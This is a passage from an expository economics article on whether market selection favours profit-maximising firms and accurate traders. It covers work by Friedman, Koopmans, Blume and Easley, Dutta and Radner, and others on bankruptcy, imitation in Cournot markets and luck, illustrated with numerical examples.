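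The difference between eligible rules matters once demand falls. Suppose the mills have 1,000 machines and can sell 1,000 tonnes a week at a price of 10. Demand then drops so that they can sell only 800 tonnes at 10, and each price cut of 1 adds 100 tonnes of sales. If every mill maximises, all the machines keep running and the price falls to 8. If every mill prices at full cost, the price stays at 10 and a fifth of the machines stand idle. An economist who assumed maximisation would predict a lower price and steady output, and would be wrong about the second industry, which looked the same as the first before the slump. If the slump is permanent, however, both industries end up with 800 machines and a price of 10, so the economist would be right about the long run.

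A slump also gives maximisers an advantage when both kinds of mill are present. Suppose each kind owns 500 machines. The maximisers charge slightly under 10, sell all they can make and roughly break even. The full-cost mills share the remaining 300 tonnes and lose 1.6 a week per machine. If the slump lasts until the full-cost mills have only 300 machines left, the maximisers' share of capacity rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. When demand recovers, all the mills make the same profit and grow in proportion. A second slump of the same size and length raises the maximisers' share to 78 per cent, and a third raises it to 98 per cent. Full-cost pricing could therefore survive very long in an industry with steady demand, but not in one with repeated long slumps.

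Selection is stricter about methods of production, leaving only the cheapest in equilibrium. If a rise in fuel prices later makes an abandoned method the cheapest, no mill will be using it, whereas maximisers would switch to it.

Nelson and Winter argued that the model counts against orthodox theory. The survivors resemble maximisers at the equilibrium price, but this gives no reason to expect them to respond as maximisers when conditions change, and economists use the theory mostly to predict such responses. Vromen considers the model a partial vindication of Friedman, because it specifies conditions under which selection leaves only firms that act as maximisers would. The example of the mills supports Vromen on where an industry ends up after a lasting change in demand, and Nelson and Winter on what happens in the meantime. The model does not establish Friedman's own broader claim that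 firms behave as maximisers under a wide range of circumstances.

### Koopmans's demand

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to how economists used the selection argument. They assumed that firms maximise profit and, when challenged, replied that competition punishes firms that do not. If that is the basis for believing in profit maximisation, Koopmans wrote in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science*, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization". He thought that selection implies maximisation only in certain circumstances. Economists can find out whether those circumstances hold by modelling how firms grow and decline, but not by assuming maximisation from the start.

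Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, did what Koopmans had asked for. They modelled a whole economy, so the prices of both inputs and outputs depend on which firms have grown. Workers receive the same amount of inputs every period, sell them to firms and spend the proceeds on goods at once, because they can neither borrow nor lend. Each capitalist owns one firm. At the start of a period he receives its revenue, spends part on his own consumption and uses the rest to buy inputs, which become goods for sale in the next period. Only a firm's owner can invest in it.

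Each firm has a fixed decision rule, which determines what it makes from the money available. A maximising firm earns the most revenue it can from that money, and other firms earn less. Owners foresee prices correctly and choose sensibly how much to save, even if their firms are badly run. The model contains no chance events, so no firm fails through bad luck.

### Patience and returns

A firm in this model grows faster if it earns a higher return or if its owner takes less money out. Suppose each owner reinvests a fixed fraction of revenue. A maximising firm earns 10 per cent and its impatient owner reinvests 90 per cent, so its capital is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 each year. A badly run firm earns 5 per cent and its patient owner reinvests 96 per cent, so its capital is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008. If both firms start with the same capital and these rates stay the same, the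 badly run firm will hold nine tenths of their combined capital after about 122 years.

Economists measure patience by a discount factor, β. An owner with a β of 0.96 values satisfaction a year from now at 96 per cent of the same satisfaction today. In the examples that Blume and Easley computed, owners reinvest exactly the fraction β of their revenue. In their general theorem owners need not save a fixed fraction, but survival still depends on the product of patience and return. Let R be the revenue that one more unit of money would bring if the owner put it into his firm. Owner 2 disappears in competition with owner 1 if the ratio

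(β₂ × R₂)/(β₁ × R₁)

multiplied together over all periods, tends to zero. This happens, for example, if the ratio is 0.99 every year.

The proof depends on how an owner divides his revenue. He saves until spending one more unit of money now would give him as much satisfaction as reinvesting it and spending the return later. An owner with a high β and a high R gains a lot by waiting, so he puts off more of his consumption. If one owner has this advantage over another for long enough, the other's consumption becomes tiny by comparison. Since the economy's output is limited, nobody's consumption can grow without limit, so the less favoured owner's consumption must fall towards zero. His firm shrinks too. He foresees this and, given what his firm earns, still prefers it to saving more.

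If two owners are equally patient, β cancels out and only returns matter. A maximiser does at least as well as any other firm with the same technology, whatever the prices, and so eventually drives out one that repeatedly does worse, even if not every year. Blume and Easley also assume that the other firm's returns do not rise as it invests more. If a firm matches the maximiser except that it earns 1 per cent less once a decade, and its owner saves the same fraction, it will still have 37 per cent as much capital as the maximiser after a thousand years. It eventually vanishes, but the theorem sets no useful limit on how long that takes. If its mistakes occur only in conditions that stop arising, the theorem does not imply that it will vanish. This is the case for the full-cost mills when demand is steady.

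The result also depends on what the firms make. If two firms with equally patient owners are each the only producer of some good, neither can disappear, however badly one of them is run. As the badly run firm's output shrinks, the price of its product rises enough to restore its return.

Even when two firms both maximise, the one with the more patient owner can outgrow the other. If returns are equal, the capital of an owner whose β is 0.95 halves relative to that of an owner whose β is 0.96 about every 66 years. Winter had pointed out that selection requires profits to lead to growth. By Blume and Easley's theorem, owners must also reinvest at similar rates, because selection will otherwise favour frugal owners over well-run firms.

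### An economy of maximisers that never settles

To make conditions as favourable as possible to the selection argument, Blume and Easley then assumed that everyone is equally patient and that at least one firm with each available technology maximises. Even so, the economy may never settle into a stable state in which every firm's share of capital is constant. If it does, the outcome is the textbook competitive equilibrium, in which no one could be better off without someone else being worse off.

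Their simplest example has two firms, both of which maximise, and two goods, say tables and chairs. From one unit of input, the first firm makes 1 table and 0.1 chairs, and the second makes 0.001 tables and 1 chair. Buyers want the goods together and do not readily replace one with the other. If the table maker has too much capital, it makes too many tables for the number of chairs, and the price of tables falls so far that the firm earns less than it would have from a smaller output. It can then afford few inputs in the next period, so tables become scarce and their price soars. The chair maker has the opposite fortunes.

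Whether these swings die out depends on how easily buyers substitute one good for the other. The economy reaches equilibrium if the elasticity of substitution is above about 0.4, meaning that when tables become 10 per cent more expensive relative to chairs, buyers reduce the number of tables they buy per chair by at least about 4 per cent. Below that level, the firms' shares of capital alternate between two values. At a slightly lower elasticity, the cycle lasts four periods, and at lower values the shares move chaotically, with the table maker's share ranging from about 20 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

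If the elasticity is one third and the firms start with equal capital, Blume and Easley's equations give the table maker a share of capital that goes from 50 per cent to 59, 47, 64, 41, 72, 36 and 79, after which it alternates between about 36 and 79. In the competitive equilibrium it would be 54. The owners see each bad period coming, but without a capital market they cannot move their money to the other firm. Both firms maximise throughout, yet the economy never makes the right mix of goods. In Alchian's example, by contrast, no factory adjusted to the wage rise, but the industry still responded as theory predicted.

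Swings of this kind can also drive out efficient firms. In a second example, four firms make tables and chairs. From one unit of input, the first makes 1 table and 0.1 chairs, the second 0.05 tables and 1 chair, the third 0.9 tables and 0.15 chairs, and the fourth 0.3 tables and 0.7 chairs. The third and fourth are inefficient because the first two, by dividing the same input between them in the right proportions, could make as many tables and more chairs. They could match the third firm's 0.9 tables, for instance, and make 0.19 chairs. The fourth firm survives once the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.36. Below about 0.12, only the two inefficient firms survive.

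The reason is that growth multiplies from one period to the next. The table gives the factor by which each firm's share of capital changes when a small newcomer joins the two-firm economy that alternates between 36 and 79 per cent. The newcomer makes only 0.4 tables and 0.4 chairs from a unit of input, while the established firms could together make about 0.53 of each.

| Firm | When tables are scarce | When chairs are scarce | Over both periods |
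|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tables | 2.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Mostly chairs | 0.33 | 3.05 | 1.00 |
| Newcomer, equal numbers | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Each specialist does far better than the newcomer in its good period, and its average factor is higher (1.33 and 1.69, against 1.14). But it loses so much in its bad period that it ends up where it started, while the newcomer's share grows by 28 per cent every two periods. The newcomer benefits from making both goods because it always has some of whichever is scarce.

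The table maker and the chair maker could remove this advantage by merging. A single owner would divide the money between the two technologies to keep the goods in balance, and Blume and Easley show that the merged firm would drive out the inefficient firms. Selection does not coordinate separate firms in this way. If the two inefficient firms are the only firms in the economy and buyers hardly substitute between tables and chairs, an entrepreneur who discovers the best way to make tables can lose everything, even if he starts with a third of all the capital.

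Blume and Easley accept that firms also learn, but doubt that learning would make the argument succeed. Even if all the firms in these examples were already maximisers, capital would still go to the wrong ones.

How much this matters for real industries is uncertain. In the examples, there are two goods, firms cannot store them, and production always takes exactly one period. A manufacturer who could keep unsold tables until the price recovered would reduce the swings. Efficient firms disappear completely only when buyers insist on buying the two goods in nearly fixed proportions. The examples prove that selection does not always lead to the competitive outcome, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails to.

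Other models do reach that outcome. Beker (2008), in *Retained earnings dynamic, internal promotions and Walrasian equilibrium*, studied firms that finance their spending from retained earnings and may pay different wages because workers' expectations of promotion differ between firms. If the firms maximise the discounted sum of their assets and sell in a competitive market, profits fall to zero in the long run, as the textbook predicts. This result supports the claim about an industry's long-run behaviour, but not the claim that selection produces maximisers, because Beker assumes that the firms maximise.

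### When investors can fund other people's firms

Firms ordinarily raise money from outside, although Friedman treated survival on outside resources as an exception. In the industry where maximisers earn 10 per cent and other firms earn 5, investors could stop the other firms' share from falling by adding a little under 5 per cent to those firms' capital each year.

Economists often expect the capital market to speed selection up instead, because investors avoid badly run firms. Blume and Easley added such a market to their model, with loans and the freedom to invest in any firm. If all investors forecast returns correctly, they never fund a firm that earns less than the best available return. The cycles disappear too, since nobody invests in tables just before a glut. But there is then hardly any selection, because firms that would not maximise never open. The result follows from investors'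 foresight, which the selection argument was supposed to do without.

If some investors hold wrong beliefs, badly run firms can open, and they last as long as the people who believe in them have money. Blume and Easley gave an example with the table maker, the chair maker and a third firm that produces only 80 per cent as much as the chair maker from the same inputs. One investor always puts 87.5 per cent of his savings into the table maker and the rest into the third firm. The other always expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. He never funds the third firm, and he thinks the other two are equally profitable, so he is indifferent to how he divides his money between them. Blume and Easley had him divide it by a rule that depends on his wealth.

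The second investor ends up with everything only if he starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of the wealth. If he starts with slightly less, he invests too little in tables, which makes tables scarce and the table maker more profitable than the chair maker. The first investor has most of his money in the table maker and gains more there than he loses on the bad firm. The economy can then keep fluctuating, with the second investor holding between about 38 and 71 per cent of the wealth, and the bad firm never runs out of funds.

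The example depends on the rule Blume and Easley chose for the second investor, and they note that other rules of the same mathematical form lead to the rational outcome from any starting point. The second investor is also rational only in a limited sense. His forecasts would be right if everybody shared them, but he does not allow for the other investor's mistakes or learn from his own. In the examples Blume and Easley considered, an investor who always forecast correctly, allowing for other people's errors, would win, and firms that only his mistaken rivals were willing to fund would close.

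Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume an investor with perfect forecasts. If a misguided investor moved all his money from one good firm to another every thirteenth period, the investor with perfect forecasts would have to know this in advance and move his own money the other way at the same moment. He would need to know even more than economic theory assumes managers know.

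## Why the firms that survive may not be the ones that maximise profit

Bad luck can ruin a well-run firm, a possibility that Blume and Easley's model excludes. Owners can protect their firm by leaving money in the business, but then they have to wait for that money. The policy that brings them the most profit may therefore make the firm less likely to survive than a more cautious policy would.

### How maximising profit can lead to bankruptcy

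Suppose that each month a firm gains 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1, so it earns 0.2 a month on average. It starts with capital of 5 and closes for good if its capital reaches zero. If its owners never take any money out, the probability that it ever closes is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 0.13, so the probability that it survives for ever is about 0.87. Most failures come early, because a firm that survives its first few years has usually built up enough capital to absorb the losses it is likely to meet.

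Now suppose the owners take out any gain that would bring the capital above 10. Ten losses in a row are then enough to close the firm, however long it has been in business. The chance that the next ten months all bring losses is only about 1 in 9,500, but the risk never goes away, so the firm is certain to fail eventually. Its average life is about 726 months, or 60 years.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, showed that a profit-maximising firm limits its capital in this way. They define profit as the expected present value of the money that owners and investors take out of the firm. Keeping an extra unit of capital in the firm makes bankruptcy less likely, but the reduction in risk shrinks as the reserve grows. At some level of capital, the owners gain as much from withdrawing one more unit as from keeping it in the firm, so they do best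 to withdraw everything above that level. If the interest rate is 0.75 per cent a month, or about 9 per cent a year, the best cap for the firm in the example is 10.

Dutta and Radner proved that such a firm is certain to fail eventually and that its expected life is finite. The proof also covers firms that can choose between safer and riskier projects, as long as every project carries some risk and extra capital adds less to average earnings than it would earn at the market rate of interest. When a maximising firm has almost run out of capital, it chooses projects as if it cared only about survival. It still fails in the end because it never lets its reserve grow beyond a fixed size.

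A more cautious firm might pay out a constant amount that is less than it earns on average. Its chance of surviving for ever is then

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

where m is average earnings per period, w is the payout, y is the starting capital and s is the variance of earnings. The formula assumes that earnings vary continuously, so it is only approximate for a firm that gains or loses 1 each month. With no payout it gives 0.88, close to the exact figure of 0.87. If the firm pays out 0.1 a month, half of what it earns on average, it survives for ever with probability about 0.65.

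From a starting capital of 5, the maximiser's payouts to investors have an expected present value of about 20, compared with about 10 for the cautious firm that pays 0.1 a month. Investors will still fund the cautious firm if other firms offer them less than 10 for the same money. In Dutta and Radner's model, the market sets the return that every firm has to offer, and firms differ in how productive they are. The owner of an unusually productive firm can offer the market return and spend the surplus on safety. For example, if the required return is 16 and the firm could pay 20, he can give investors four fifths of what a maximiser would pay out and leave the rest in the firm as a reserve.

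Competition for funds forces every firm to maximise only if the market return equals the best return that any firm could offer. This could happen if enough equally excellent firms existed to use up all the available money. The funded firms would then all maximise, and all would eventually fail.

### Entry, refinancing and takeover

New firms can replace the maximisers that fail, but Dutta and Radner showed that this does not keep maximisers in the majority. Suppose ten firms like the one in the example open every month. Nine maximise, and the tenth is cautious and pays out 0.1 a month. The number of maximisers levels off at about 6,500, when failures balance new openings. The number of cautious firms that will never fail rises by about 0.65 a month without limit, so cautious firms eventually outnumber maximisers by an ever-growing margin.

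However, these everlasting firms would take more than 800 years to overtake the maximisers. The wait is shorter if earnings are more volatile relative to the interest rate. If each gain or loss covers a year instead of a month and the interest rate is 5 per cent a year, the best cap on capital is only 3. Maximisers then last about 21 years on average, and the everlasting firms outnumber them after less than 300 years. Most industries don't keep the same technology even that long, so the theorem is a poor guide to which firms are in an industry today.

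Counting firms can also understate how much wealth maximisers control. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim at survival come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining maximisers hold most of the wealth.

It is also unclear why a profitable firm should close because it has run out of cash. After ten bad months, the business in the example still earns 0.2 a month on average. If investors put in 10 to restart it and ran it as a maximiser would, it would be worth about 26 to them. They would let it close only if the cost of raising the money, such as legal fees and poor terms, came to more than about 16. Dutta and Radner concede that their main analysis in effect assumes infinite refinancing costs. They argue that if the costs rise with each rescue, investors will eventually refuse. They also suggest that investors who cannot tell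 bad luck from bad management may want to dismiss an entrepreneur once losses reach a certain level.

Takeovers threaten the cautious firm instead. If the firm that pays out 0.1 a month lasts for fifty years, it will on average hold more than 60 in cash. But if investors expect its policy to continue, its shares are worth at most 13, the present value of 0.1 a month for ever. A buyer could pay several times that price, withdraw all but 10 of the cash and still make a profit. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model. They expect that a takeover will be unprofitable if it costs enough, and that with moderate costs the threat will limit hoarding without ending it. In this example the costs would have to be very large to deter a buyer.

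Part of the dispute with Friedman is about what "profit" means. Dutta and Radner chose not to define it as the present value of earnings, because a firm could then maximise profit by never paying out any money. They note that Nelson and Winter equate profit with earnings, and that the market would select maximisers if the firms in Nelson and Winter's model were fully rational. Whether a firm that keeps all its money is a maximiser therefore depends on the definition.

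The argument also requires that some owners prefer safety to profit. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) asked laboratory subjects to withdraw earnings from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random. Subjects moved decisively towards the most profitable policy when it also gave a high chance of survival, but persistently held too much cash when profit and survival conflicted sharply. Cautious owners of the kind Dutta and Radner describe may therefore be common, although a manager who answers to shareholders is in a different position from these subjects.

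### Hurting a rival more than oneself

In Dutta and Radner's model, firms compete for investors' money but not for customers. When a few large firms sell the same product, each firm's output affects the price they all receive, and a firm can improve its position by making its rivals worse off.

Suppose two firms can produce a good at a cost of 10 a unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each produces 30 units, the price is 40 and each makes a profit of 900. Neither can earn more as long as the other stays at 30. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838. The table shows what happens when one or both firms produce 45.

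| Firm A's output | Firm B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

By moving from 30 to 45, firm A loses 225 in profit, but B loses 450. If survival depends on doing better than one's competitors, A has improved its chances even though it makes less money. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called such behaviour "spiteful" and used it against Friedman's claim that profit maximisation summarises the conditions for survival. A firm that departs from maximisation may reduce its own chance of survival and still be more likely to survive than its rivals.

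Suppose that each firm must earn 500 to cover its fixed costs. Both survive if each produces 30 units, but only A survives if it expands to 45. If the fixed costs were 400, both would survive either way, and expanding would reduce A's profit by 225 without eliminating its rival. Spite therefore helps a firm survive only where survival depends on relative profit, or where the firm can stop its rival from covering its fixed costs while still covering its own.

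A firm with foresight might make the same move to maximise long-run profit. Once B has closed, A has the market to itself, and 45 units is the most profitable output. It yields a profit of 2,025 per period, which more than makes up for a few periods at 675. An observer could not tell from the first few periods whether A was spiteful or patient. Schaffer's argument does not depend on A's motive, because a firm that produced 45 units out of habit would have the same advantage over B.

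This kind of advantage also requires market power. With two firms, the Cournot output is 30 each, and the price falls to cost at 45 each. With ten firms, the figures are 8.2 and 9, so maximising profit differs much less from staying ahead of one's rivals. In an industry of many small firms, such as the one Enke had in mind when he defended the selection argument, no firm can noticeably hurt the others.

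### How imitation drives profits to zero

The same comparison matters if firms copy whoever earns the most instead of failing. In the example, B sees that A earns a profit of 675 from 45 units while B earns 450 from 30. If B copies A, both produce 45 and neither makes any profit.

Imitation will not lead them back. If the two firms produce x and y, the first firm's profit minus the second's is

(45 − y)² − (45 − x)²

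so whichever firm is closer to 45 earns more. Suppose both are at 45 and A returns to 30. Its profit rises from zero to 450, but B's rises to 675. Anyone who copies the more profitable firm will choose 45 again.

Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved a general version of this result. In his model, a fixed number of firms choose how much to produce, tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. As experiments become very rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the "Walrasian" outcome, in which each produces what it would choose if it took the market price as given. When unit costs are constant, as in the example, the price at this outcome equals unit cost. All the firms sell at the same price, so as long as it exceeds unit cost, the firm with the largest output earns the most and the others copy it. If the price falls below unit cost,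 the firm with the smallest output loses the least, and total output falls as the others copy it. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other situations with a similar structure, such as the use of a common resource.

The result is awkward for Friedman. The industry reaches the textbook outcome of perfect competition, even if it contains only two firms. An economist would predict this outcome correctly by assuming that each firm maximises profit without considering its own effect on the price. But imitation produces the outcome by leading the firms away from maximising the profit actually available to them. Either firm would earn more by cutting its output.

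The result depends on what firms compare. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, showed that if imitators also remember at least one earlier period, any output between the Cournot and the competitive level can be a long-run outcome. In the example, firms that remember earning 900 at 30 units will see that this is more than the 675 A now makes at 45, and both will go back to 30.

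*Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that a small difference in costs also undermines the theorem. Suppose both firms produce 45, but A's unit cost is 9.9 instead of 10. If A cuts its output to 44, the price rises to 11, and A makes 48.4 while B makes 45. B then copies A's smaller output, although A made more because of its lower cost. With even the slightest cost difference, firms that follow the imitation rule will, in the long run, spend some time at every outcome in which they all produce the same amount. Yet when Apesteguia and colleagues ran such markets in the laboratory, the competitive outcome predicted the results well.

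### Imitation in laboratory markets

An earlier experiment tested whether people imitate at all in such markets. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, put 120 subjects into groups of four, who played as competing firms for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1. Total output would be 49.5 if the four firms maximised their joint profit, 79.2 in the Cournot equilibrium and 99 in the competitive outcome. In each period after the first, each subject had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change output. The experimenters divided the groups into five sets and gave each set different information.

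| What subjects learned | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|
| Demand and costs, rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs, each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Own profit only | 93.6 |
| A few general facts about the market, each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing about the market, each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

Subjects who knew demand and costs produced significantly more when they could also see how much each rival produced and earned, as the theory of imitation predicts. Seeing rivals' results also raised output among subjects who knew nothing about the market. With a few general facts about the market, groups came close to the competitive output of 99.

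The averages exaggerate how much people imitated. Subjects who saw only their own profit also produced well above the Cournot level, even though they had nobody to copy. Those in the last row made losses in almost every period, which no theory of successful imitation explains. Huck and colleagues suspected that these subjects had trouble understanding the situation. Among the 24 subjects who knew demand and costs and also saw each rival's results, 16 moved significantly towards the output that would have been most profitable given what the others had just produced, and only six towards the output of the most profitable firm. A few determined imitators may have been enough to raise the output of their groups.

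Forty periods may also have been too few. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2013), Daniel Friedman (not Milton), Huck and colleagues ran a similar experiment for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. Their 72 subjects played in groups of two or three and changed partners after every 400 periods. They did not know how their profits depended on output, but they saw what everyone in the group had produced and earned.

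In groups of two, the competitive output was 6 each, the Cournot output 3 and the output that maximised joint profit 0.1. Median output was 4.5 in the first 50 periods, consistent with earlier experiments, then fell to 0.57 in the second block of 400 periods and 0.28 in the third. Median profit in the final block was 68.5, almost the maximum of 69 that two cooperating firms could earn. In groups of three, where the competitive output was 4 and the Cournot output 2.7, median output fell more slowly, from 3.5 to 2.1.

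Subjects seem to have changed the rule they followed. In the first 50 periods, they tended to copy the most profitable member of the group. Later they tended to match the average output of the others, and to keep changing their output in a direction that had raised their own profit. Matching makes collusion stable because when one player expands output, the others soon do the same. Subjects never learned which output would have been most profitable given what the others produced, so they reached high profits without becoming maximisers in Cournot's sense.

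These groups were very small. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth concluded from a later experiment that "four remain many" even with 1,200 periods, which suggests that larger groups do not escape competition as easily.

These experiments are about imitation, which Alchian had proposed as the economic counterpart of heredity. They show that copying successful rivals can lower everyone's profit, and that people may stop copying once they have had enough time to notice this. They do not test selection by failure. Nobody went out of business, and Huck and colleagues paid their subjects a fixed sum each period so that they could not lose money overall.

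### When longer survival means less skill

Bankruptcy and rivalry create a conflict between profit and survival. But even when higher profit always improves a firm's chances, the longest survivors may not be the best run. Alchian argued that luck can explain long survival when everyone behaves alike. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed in *When More Selection is Worse* that more rounds of selection can reduce the share of good firms among the survivors, even if some firms are better than others.

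In their model, each firm's performance is the sum of skill and luck. Half the firms have high skill, which adds 1 to performance, and the other half have low skill, which adds nothing. Each firm draws its luck when it opens and keeps it until it closes. In every period, the lowest-performing tenth of firms closes, so the performance needed to survive keeps rising.

The outcome depends on how common extreme luck is. If luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of skilled firms among the survivors keeps rising. Denrell and colleagues compared the normal distribution with a "long-tailed" one, in which extreme luck is much more common. In a long-tailed distribution, a firm whose luck exceeds a very high level almost certainly exceeds it by more than 1, or by more than any other fixed amount. The following table applies their formula to a normal distribution and to the long-tailed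 Cauchy distribution, assuming that no new firms replace those that close.

| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share of survivors, normal luck | Skilled share of survivors, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

With long-tailed luck, the share of skilled firms among the survivors peaks at 67 per cent after about nine periods. After 25 periods, when only 7 per cent of the original firms remain, it has dropped to 55 per cent. Someone who wanted to learn good practice from the survivors would do better to study them after nine periods than after 25.

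This happens because an unskilled firm needs more luck than a skilled one to clear the same bar. When the bar is at 2, the surviving unskilled firms all have luck above 2, and many have far more than they need. A skilled firm needs luck of only 1, so a larger share of the skilled firms are just above the bar. About 69 per cent of the remaining skilled firms close as the bar rises from 2 to 5, compared with 57 per cent of the unskilled ones.

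Denrell and colleagues stated the condition in terms of the hazard rate of luck. At any level of luck, this is the density of firms at that level divided by the proportion above it. It measures how quickly a rising bar removes the surviving firms. If the bar is at c, unskilled firms at the bar have luck c and skilled firms have luck c − 1. Unskilled firms therefore close at a higher rate if the hazard rate is higher at c than at c − 1. For a normal distribution the hazard rate always rises, so selection always increases the share of skilled firms. For a long-tailed distribution it eventually falls towards zero, and the skilled share then approaches its starting value, 50 per cent in the example.

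In this model, selection raises the skilled share and then reverses most of that gain, though the share never falls below its starting level. Average performance keeps rising, so an investor who cares only about profit has no reason to object. But a lucky firm with low skill is not maximising profit, because it would earn 1 more if it were better run. The fall in the skilled share therefore matters for Friedman's claim. It also matters to anyone who wants to copy a successful firm, because copying the firm's methods does not reproduce its luck.

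The decline occurs only if luck persists. If firms drew fresh luck every period, each period would be a new test of skill. If the bar stayed at 1 and luck followed the Cauchy distribution, a skilled firm would pass half the time and an unskilled firm a quarter of the time. After three periods, skilled firms would make up 89 per cent of the survivors. Winter had shown that selection needs behaviour to persist, but in this model persistent luck works against selection. Persistent behaviour and persistent luck are often hard to separate. A software company that gained an early lead by accident may keep it for years because users want the program that everyone else has.

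Skill must also make only a limited difference. Denrell and colleagues give the example of a sprint, where no amount of luck will let someone who normally runs 100 metres in 15 seconds finish in under ten. Average skill also declined in their simulations when skill followed a normal distribution and luck a long-tailed one, but it rose when both had long tails. The skilled share still eventually fell when new firms could enter with a 90 per cent chance of copying a survivor's level of skill, though it did not fall when new firms always copied a survivor's level.

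Selection through growth can have the same effect as selection through failure. In another simulation, no firm closed, but in each period firms with above-average performance grew by 10 per cent and the others shrank by 10 per cent. When luck had a long-tailed distribution, the average skill in the industry, weighted by firms' size, first rose and then fell as the best performer took over nearly the whole market. That firm was usually very lucky and not much more likely to be skilled than an average performer.

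Finally, the share of skilled firms can fall only if the level of performance needed to survive rises. If firms only have to cover their costs, that level is fixed, and skilled firms keep whatever advantage they have gained. A market that keeps removing the weakest remaining firms can eventually undo that advantage.

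## Selection among investors and the case for utility maximisation

A growing firm has to make its new plants work like its old ones. An investor who grows richer does not have this problem, because the same person makes the decisions with more money. As long as he keeps to the same decision rule, its influence on prices grows with his wealth. Growth in wealth can therefore serve the same function in selection as inheritance, even though nothing reproduces.

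Economists have used this idea to explain why financial markets might price assets well. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight and bring prices closer to true values. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, study this process without imitation. They argue that money may change hands much faster than traders learn from one another in well-developed financial markets. They expect imitation to matter more in a slow market, such as housing in a small town.

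### Two traders and a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Before each toss, two traders bet all their money, and they then split the pool in proportion to what each bet on the winning side. One trader knows the odds and puts 60 per cent of his money on heads. The other thinks the coin is fair and splits his money evenly. Each starts with 100.

| Trader | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails |
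|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | 60 | 40 | 109.1 | 88.9 |
| Thinks the coin is fair | 50 | 50 | 90.9 | 111.1 |

Each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

a round. It has to reach ln 99, or about 4.6, for the first trader to be 99 times as rich as the second, which takes about 228 rounds on average. The result is the same if both traders spend an equal fraction of their wealth on living expenses. Luck matters for a long time, though. The mistaken trader is ahead after 20 rounds in about 40 per cent of cases, and after 228 rounds in about 6 per cent.

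The price of a bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 0.55 and approaches the true probability, 0.6, as the better-informed trader's share of wealth grows, even though neither trader changes his beliefs. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares change here exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. A statistician who began by giving the two beliefs equal odds would also multiply the odds in favour of the 0.6 belief by 1.2 after a head and by 0.8 after a tail.

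Selection can move the market price only to a belief that some trader already holds. Suppose that two traders' beliefs are 0.5 and 0.72. While they are equally rich, the price is 0.61, very close to the truth. But 0.5 is the more accurate belief, so the trader who holds it gains wealth and the price drifts down to 0.5. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish between markets that balance traders' beliefs and markets that select among them. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* explains that the two conflict, because a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors.

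### Growth of wealth and expected profit

In 1992 Blume and Easley found that such a market favours the rules for saving and betting that give the highest expected growth rate of wealth share. A trader achieves this rate if he saves at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else and divides his bets in proportion to the true probabilities. If only one trader has the best rule, he ends up with all the wealth.

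A sufficiently patient trader with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility would choose this rule. Logarithmic utility means that every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Logarithms matter because wealth multiplies from round to round, so its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors by which it multiplies. Norman shows that, under certain conditions including logarithmic utility, traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamic.

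Other rational traders can lose. Suppose a third trader joins the coin market with a small sum. She knows the odds and wants only to maximise her expected winnings, so she puts everything on heads as long as the bet costs less than 0.6. At a price of 0.55 she can expect to gain 9 per cent a round, compared with 1 per cent for the trader who divides his money 60 to 40. But she is ruined by the first tail, which comes after two and a half rounds on average, and the trader who wrongly thinks the coin is fair outlasts her.

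Selection therefore favours people who act as if they had one particular utility function, which is a much narrower claim than that it favours utility maximisation in general. A trader who prefers to spend his money early may also get what he wants and still disappear from the market, leaving it to thriftier people.

Utility maximisation alone rules out almost no way of forecasting. Blume and Easley show that any rule for forecasting the next outcome from past ones, however foolish, is one that some Bayesian with odd enough initial beliefs would follow. Economists who want to predict prices therefore have to assume something about traders' beliefs, and selection is one possible reason to expect those beliefs to be accurate.

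### When risk attitudes do not matter

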